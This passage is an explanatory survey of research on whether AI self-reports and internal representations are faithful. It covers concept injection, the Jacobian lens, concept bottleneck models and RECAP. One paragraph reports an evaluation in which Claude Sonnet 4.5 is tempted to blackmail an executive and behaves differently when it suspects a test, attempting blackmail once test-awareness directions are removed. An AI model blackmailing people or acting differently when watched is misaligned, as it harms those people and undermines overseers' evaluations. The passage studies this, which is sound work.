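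CST-RL resets the agent during play, with a probability of 3 percent at each step. The other two variants simulate resets on recordings of earlier play. CST-MR reduces the squared distance ‖m′ − m‖² between the memory m′ that the agent forms from the message and the next memory m that it would have had without the reset. When the messages were sentences, CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or left it unresponsive to its messages. Sentences worked less well in general, perhaps because they cover only one duck. Correlational faithfulness was about the same with causal self-talk as with the two simpler decoders.

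Roy and colleagues also used the messages to help the agent. They shuffled the tags before every trial, so that remembering was useless, and inserted a true message about where the ducks were. Agents trained with causal self-talk could use the message to earn rewards.

The way memory was reset in training limits what these results imply for explanation. Training always reset the memory to the start of the episode, so changing a message effectively required wiping the memory too. An agent could learn to use its memory when it has one and its message when it doesn't. It would pass the test even though its messages played no part in its ordinary behaviour. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the need for the reset, and suggest resetting to more recent memories so that the agent has to combine the message with what it still remembers.

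The paper acknowledges other limits. The message has to contain everything that matters for behaviour, which is feasible with four ducks but unrealistic in a complex environment. CST-RL may have done best because accurate messages also earn the most reward in this task. Training requires the true answers, and it is not yet known how well the method works with less data or in unfamiliar situations. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also have to mention goals and plans.

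### Injecting a concept into a language model

Language models can describe their own states without being trained to. But they learned from text full of people describing their thoughts, so a fluent answer is poor evidence that a model is reporting its actual states. To check an answer, researchers need to know what the activations contain, and one way to know is to insert the content themselves.

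Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report a concept added to their activations. He recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a concept vector for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added a multiple of the vector to its activations at one layer.

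Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect one. An answer counted only if the model claimed to detect a concept before mentioning it, since otherwise it might have worked out what was injected by reading its own words.

Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, so naming the concept is the less surprising half of the result. It isn't obvious why the vector should also make the model answer "yes". To check whether the vectors just make "yes" more likely in general, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also considered that the model might claim a detection only because doing so let it mention bread. When the prompt invited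 the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 percent.

The ability is fragile, however. When the model was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed one. The model described one injected concept, taken from text in capital letters, as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be confabulated.

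In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the answer an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model often accepted the word as intended and confabulated a reason for it. Its report of an intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state.

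### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) reproduced the detection result in open models, again with no false alarms under several prompts. They also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma3-27B. By default, a group of "gate" features in its later layers pushes the answer towards "no". Injected vectors activate other features that suppress these gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

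Training after the initial text prediction seems essential for detecting injections. The untuned version of Gemma claimed an injection in 42 percent of trials without one and in about 40 percent of trials with one, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. Yet some of that later training also hides the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

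Prompts matter just as much. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed one message. They then stopped the injection, asked the model about it in the next message, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

| Text supplied with the question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
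|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Filler of the same length as the explanation | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Explanation of how a model could introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| Poetic text about attention | 46.9% | 30.2% |

With the poetic text, an injection made "yes" less likely. The model also could not name concepts without options, though it did better when choosing from a list of nine. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that open models could detect an injection but not reliably identify it, and fell back on common guesses such as "apple".

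Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same occasions, so a correct report doesn't show which of the two the model detected. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone, with no injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from effects of the prompt. The researchers had no access to the Claude model Lindsey used, so they couldn't test it.

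Researchers have re-examined studies in which a model learns from examples to predict a label computed from its own activations. The model might succeed only by guessing the label from the input. One study labelled prompts by how strongly a model's stored knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. On one version of the task, Gemma 3-27B predicted its own label correctly 48 percent of the time, while a probe given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 percent.

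Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown introspection in a strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own representations. Lindsey also says that his experiments don't show this directly. Explanation may not require this kind of introspection. A dashboard warning light has no representation of itself, and drivers can still rely on it. It matters more whether the light comes on for one fault or for many. If a model gives the same report for an injection and for a strange prompt, we can infer at most that something was unusual, which explains very little about an answer.

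### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Researchers can also look for reportable states directly in a model's activations. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies its last layer's activations by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. Using this method, vgel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent near layer 60 of 64 under the best conditions. It then fell sharply in the last two layers, so the model's written answers understated what its activations contained.

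The logit lens assumes that all layers encode words in the same way. This is roughly true near the end of the network but not earlier on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one. Each entry in this matrix measures how much one number in the last layer changes when one number in layer ℓ changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions. The lens then reads an activation as

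lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activations as the model's last step does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves the activations unchanged, this is the logit lens.

For example, suppose a model has two activations per layer, and W_U takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "eight" from the second. A middle layer contains (0, 3), so the logit lens gives "eight". But if the later layers swap the two numbers, J_ℓ · h_ℓ is (3, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

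Averaging identifies what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. But if an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses the effect.

### A small share of the activity

The lens assigns each token a direction in a layer's activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as every vector that can be made by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a common channel through which the brain's specialised processes share a small amount of information.

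To test whether a model's reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the outside part. The outside part's effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. As in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, a part's share of the variance poorly predicted its influence on the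 output.

The J-space also carries steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

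Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, "eight". This counts against the objection that the "spider" direction contains a bit of "eight", so that swapping it just replaces one answer with another. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Intermediate results also came before the answer in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

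Several operations can use the same direction. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially numbers.

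The J-space accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variance in activations at any layer. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at any point.

### When the report and the behaviour come apart

Some activity outside the J-space shapes what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

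The model must therefore have used information about the language in at least two ways, only one of which involved the J-space. Its report was causally connected to an internal state and to the inference about the author, but did not explain how the model continued the text.

A question can also create the state that the answer describes. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines in roughly the right place, but no character count appears in the lens, and changing the counts there does not affect the line breaks. When someone asks for the length of a line, numbers appear in the lens and the answer depends on them. The answer may well be correct, but it comes from a representation the model did not need for breaking lines.

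### Suppressing the J-space

To see what depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to write next. Even under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a text. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step, like the one about spiders, fell to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps then held what the J-space would otherwise have held.

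Removing particular words from a model's internal representations can expose hidden tendencies. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

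Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offers a more mundane explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Removing a word's direction makes the word harder for the model to write, and what a model writes affects what it does next, so the intervention might have worked through the written text. Nanda still expects some effect that didn't come through the text, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

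### Limits of the lens

The lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The output is only a ranked list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear without any indication of how they are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone. In roughly the first third of the network, the output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or the lens fails to read them.

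Nanda and two collaborators tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced the core findings, some of them weakly. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is less capable. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the sceptic's explanation could still be right for that model. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He considers the lens a useful but noisy approximation to it, expects many false positives, and would use it more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

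Another response, by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, questions how unified this memory is. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning. But these might become available through many independent mechanisms and have little influence on one another, which would make them a collection rather than a single workspace. The lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so their influence on much of the later processing isn't surprising. The vocabulary also distorts any count of concepts, since "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" are separate tokens, while "sheepdog" may not be a single token.

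### What a self-report adds to the raw states

Unlike raw activations, a self-report is already in words, but its faithfulness is harder to judge because the experiments test different causal directions. Roy and colleagues changed the report and observed the behaviour, while Lindsey changed the internal state and observed the report. A report can pass either test and fail the other. A warning light would pass only Lindsey's test, because the engine controls the light but covering the light doesn't alter the engine. The duck-finding agent's messages might pass only Roy and colleagues' test, since the agent might obey any message someone inserts even if its own messages described its memory badly.

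The spider question comes closest to what an explanation needs, because the same kind of representation supports both the model's reports and its reasoning. "It was thinking of a spider" is then a readable claim about something that affected the answer, and researchers can check it with a swap. This is an improvement over a decoder whose output affects nothing. But this advantage holds only for the states and tasks that researchers have tested this way, and the Spanish passage shows how easily it can be absent in a similar task.

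Even a correct report of this kind names an intermediate result without describing the method that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, compare this with people, who can often report the slow steps of their reasoning but invent explanations for much else. They cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. Similarly, the Jacobian lens can show 21 and then 42 on the way to 49, but not how the network doubled the 21.

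## Can networks be trained so that their representations are readable?

All the tools described so far are meant for reading the internal states of networks that were not trained to be readable. Another approach is to train a network so that its intermediate states correspond to terms people already know. Roy and colleagues considered such structured networks hard to scale and likely to perform worse. Since 2022, researchers have tried the idea on much larger networks.

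### Correcting a bird's shoulder

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the approach its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from that list alone. Training examples must be labeled with the right concepts as well as the right answer.

Suppose such a network identifies birds from three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and picks the species with the highest total:

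- crow = 2·black
- red-winged blackbird = black + 3·red − 2·yellow
- yellow-headed blackbird = black + 3·yellow − 2·red

It sees a photograph of a red-winged blackbird whose shoulder is in shadow.

| | Black plumage | Red shoulder | Yellow head | Crow | Red-winged | Yellow-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own concepts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| After a correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | −1.1 |

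Suppose the network answers "crow" for a bird with a red shoulder. A birdwatcher who reads the concepts can see that the network scored "red shoulder" at only 0.1, change the score to 1, and get the right answer. The birdwatcher doesn't have to search for the right direction before intervening, because the network computes its answer from these same concepts. However, the concepts don't explain how the network got 0.1 from the pixels.

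### Leakage

A unit can carry more than its name admits. Suppose a network has to tell crows from red-winged blackbirds using only the concept "black plumage". Both birds are black, so the concept by itself is useless. But in the training photographs the crows are on streets and the blackbirds are in marshes, and the network learns to score black plumage as 0.95 on a street and 0.90 in a marsh. It then computes

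crow score − blackbird score = 100·(black − 0.925),

which is 2.5 for the street and −2.5 for the marsh. The network gets every bird right. It also gets every concept right, if any score above 0.5 counts as "black". Someone reading the explanation would learn that the bird is a crow because its plumage is black. And if they corrected the marsh bird's 0.90 to a perfect 1, the difference would become 7.5 and the network would call it a crow.

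Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Marconato and colleagues point out that it can happen even when a network is trained on concept labels, and that measuring concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. A leaking unit responds to more than one of their imaginary knobs. In this case, showing the network the same bird against a different background would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of testing backgrounds.

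*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Someone could calculate exactly how much this unit contributes to an output and still be misled by its label. In the terms used earlier, their account would be right about the vehicle but incomplete about the content.

Koh and colleagues address leakage by training the last step on the true concept labels instead of the network's predictions. That step then receives only 0s and 1s during training, so it cannot learn to use the decimals. In the example, though, it could no longer distinguish the two birds. Leakage helps a network most when the list of concepts is too short for the task, as any list would be for a language model.

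### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs dealt with this by adding unnamed concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in hidden words in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. This also helps interpretability, because hiding a word to test whether it mattered gives the model a kind of input that was very common in training.

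To get the named concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into a library. A smaller model used the library to label the whole training corpus. Each label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. Steerling gives every token its own probability p for the concept, and training compares the label with

probability for the passage = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₃)…

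Two tokens at 0.5 and the rest at 0 give 0.75, for example.

The concept module sits between the last layer and the output. It splits the hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,732 named concepts, and u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed ones. The residual ε is the rest of h. A word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

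The three parts add up exactly to h whatever k and u contain, because ε is defined as h − k − u. One could split the last hidden state of any language model the same way along random directions, and the contributions would still add up. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Whether the concepts matter depends on the training, which randomly drops parts of the residual and penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts. It also replaces some of the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, as Koh and colleagues did.

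A test on a smaller model shows how much the true labels matter. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promotes fit the concept's name. When training continued to substitute true labels half of the time, the average rating climbed to about 3.7. When the share fell to zero, the rating stalled near 2.6. The model's language performance was the same in both cases, so the concepts had come loose from their names without any outward sign. (The final model phased out the true labels only late in training, and its rating held at about 3.8.)

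### How much goes through the names

The main evidence that Steerling relies on its concepts is a measure called concept contribution:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The measure averaged 0.876 before the model learned to follow instructions and 0.893 afterwards. But it counts both named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 7 and the residual 1, the measure is 8/9, or 0.89, although the named concepts contribute only a ninth of the total.

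In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". The named concepts accounted for 7 to 18 percent of the contribution, depending on the token, and the unnamed ones for most of the rest. The strongest named concept for "popular" was, appropriately, about being popular or famous, but for "Python" it was about names of data types. One sentence is thin evidence that this pattern is typical, but a figure of 0.89 doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

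People can name the other concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by finding the words that each one promotes most, much as the logit lens does with activations. The results include concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. The names are plausible but, like other translations made after training, they may be wrong.

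When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model without the residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the full model, reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several tests. A network may need an unrestricted channel like the residual while it learns and rely on it less later, which would explain both results.

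### Turning a concept up

A more direct test is to change a concept and read what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random and added each one's direction separately to the model's hidden states while it wrote 128 tokens. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and from 0 to 2 for writing quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

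| Stage of training | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main training | none | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main training | describe the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main training | add the direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | add the direction | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Adding a concept's direction brought out the concept more strongly than prompting for it did, but made the writing worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. As part of the further training, the researchers therefore added concept directions and trained the model to activate the matching concept and to prefer words typical of it. Even then, the combined score only reached about the level that prompting had achieved before.

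In Morishige's example, a model asked to complete a sentence about the most important thing when renting an apartment wrote about location. With the concept for tenant–landlord law turned up, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At higher settings, the text turned into repeated tokens.

These results show that the named directions can steer the model, but they are weaker evidence that the same concepts explain what it writes without steering. The model was trained to follow the added directions, much as the duck-finding agent was trained to follow its messages. The researchers also add each direction in layers before the concept module, so its effect can reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the residual. A more informative test would be to remove a concept that became active on its own in ordinary text, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the change in wording fits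 the concept's name.

In a study of the names, annotators saw the words most typical of each concept's passages and judged that 55 percent of the lists formed a recognisable concept, 27 percent were borderline and 17 percent were incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the library's names above names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). So the names suit the passages, but the researchers fixed them before training the model, and the study doesn't test what Steerling's units do.

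### What readability costs

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent before instruction training. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. After instruction training, on a different set of tests, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent and five comparable models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4 percent. These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts lower the scores, because the models also differ in their data and architecture.

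Better evidence comes from smaller models that Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models somewhat worse, but the penalty didn't grow with scale. Their paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls this a "fixed tax". The module's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone to 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

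The overhead shrinks as the model grows because the library stays the same size. This is promising for the approach, but the library may have to grow too if more capable models need many more concepts to describe what they do.

### Fewer connections instead of names

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make networks readable without using a list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which people can follow by hand.

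For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, leaving what is called a circuit. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

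People still supply the names, but there is much less to name, and the wiring shows what each unit does with its inputs. The drawbacks are far greater than Steerling's. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. So far, this makes them more useful for studying how small networks work than for replacing large ones.

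### Keeping chosen content decodable

A cheaper option leaves the path to the output alone and only asks that certain information be easy to find. This is the idea behind RECAP, the method with which Dingeto followed up his audit of individual claims in verbalizers' explanations. During training, small linear predictors read the model's activations at one layer and try to recover chosen facts about the text. Their errors count towards the model's own loss:

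total loss = language-modelling loss + w·(predictors' loss)

The weight w sets how much the predictors matter. Training adjusts both the model and the predictors, so the model learns activations from which the chosen facts are easy to read.

Dingeto tested this by continuing the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The chosen facts included whether each of a set of words had appeared in the recent text. He then discarded the predictors and trained new probes, since the originals might have worked only because they and the model had adapted to each other. The table gives the probes' AUC, the probability that they score a text containing the word higher than one without it. It also gives the increase in language-modelling loss, in nats.

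| Target words | Predictors' loss | Weight w | Cost (nats) | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | simple | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | simple | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

A 0.01-nat increase in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average, and over three runs this increase was indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the probability is 13 to 18 percent lower.

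The balanced loss prevents a shortcut. If a word appears in one text in a hundred, a predictor can be right 99 percent of the time by always answering "absent". With 512 words and the simple loss, the predictors did this. Their loss fell even though the new probes found nothing, so the training figures alone would have suggested success.

The content was now decodable but still hard to put into words. Dingeto trained a new verbalizer on the activations of the model with 64 target words. Only 44 to 46 percent of the words it named were in the text, compared with about 6 percent for the control model. The verbalizer named only 29 percent of the words it should have found, and a probe that found the same share was right about 80 percent of the time. In the made-up stories that Dingeto used to expose private codes, RECAP worked almost perfectly and the codes disappeared, but those stories have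 a handful of fixed slots.

The probe may therefore be more useful as a check on the verbalizer. It separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control model. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who could edit the explanation but not the activation. The attacker swapped a true word for a false one, choosing the swap that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, while the AUC on the control model fell to 0.51, which is about chance.

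This protection covers only the chosen words. For other words, the RECAP model's probe did no better than the control's. Further training without the predictors also makes the content harder to decode within a few hundred steps.

A more basic limit is that RECAP makes information decodable without making the model use it. The predictors could succeed even if the network stored the chosen facts in idle units like h3. Dingeto reports something close to this, finding that replacing the activations that held the chosen content hardly changed the model's behaviour. RECAP can help catch a false statement about what a model has stored, but it can't show why the model gave its answer.

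### Choosing the words in advance

Steerling's concepts and RECAP's targets both require someone to decide beforehand what will be worth reading in the network. A fixed list gives every training run the same vocabulary, which lets people compare models and know in advance where to intervene. Two sparse autoencoders, by contrast, can find different features even when trained on the same network.

But the list of named concepts reflects what people expected. Steerling's library comes from the topics of its training texts, and 38 percent of its concepts fall under science. Of the 33,732 labels, about 80 describe tone and only 8 are categories relevant to alignment, although an auditor would want the most detail about alignment. No such list could have included the chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero. The unnamed concepts could represent ideas like these, but people would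 again have to translate them.

Topics are also a limited kind of explanation, because a topic such as "Tenant–landlord law" describes what a passage is about, not how the model decided what to write next. Steerling's concept module reads the hidden state after all 32 layers, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make those layers understandable. If Steerling's middle layers used "spider" as an intermediate step in answering the question about the web-spinning animal, the concept module might correctly list numbers and counting among the reasons for "eight" but omit the spider.
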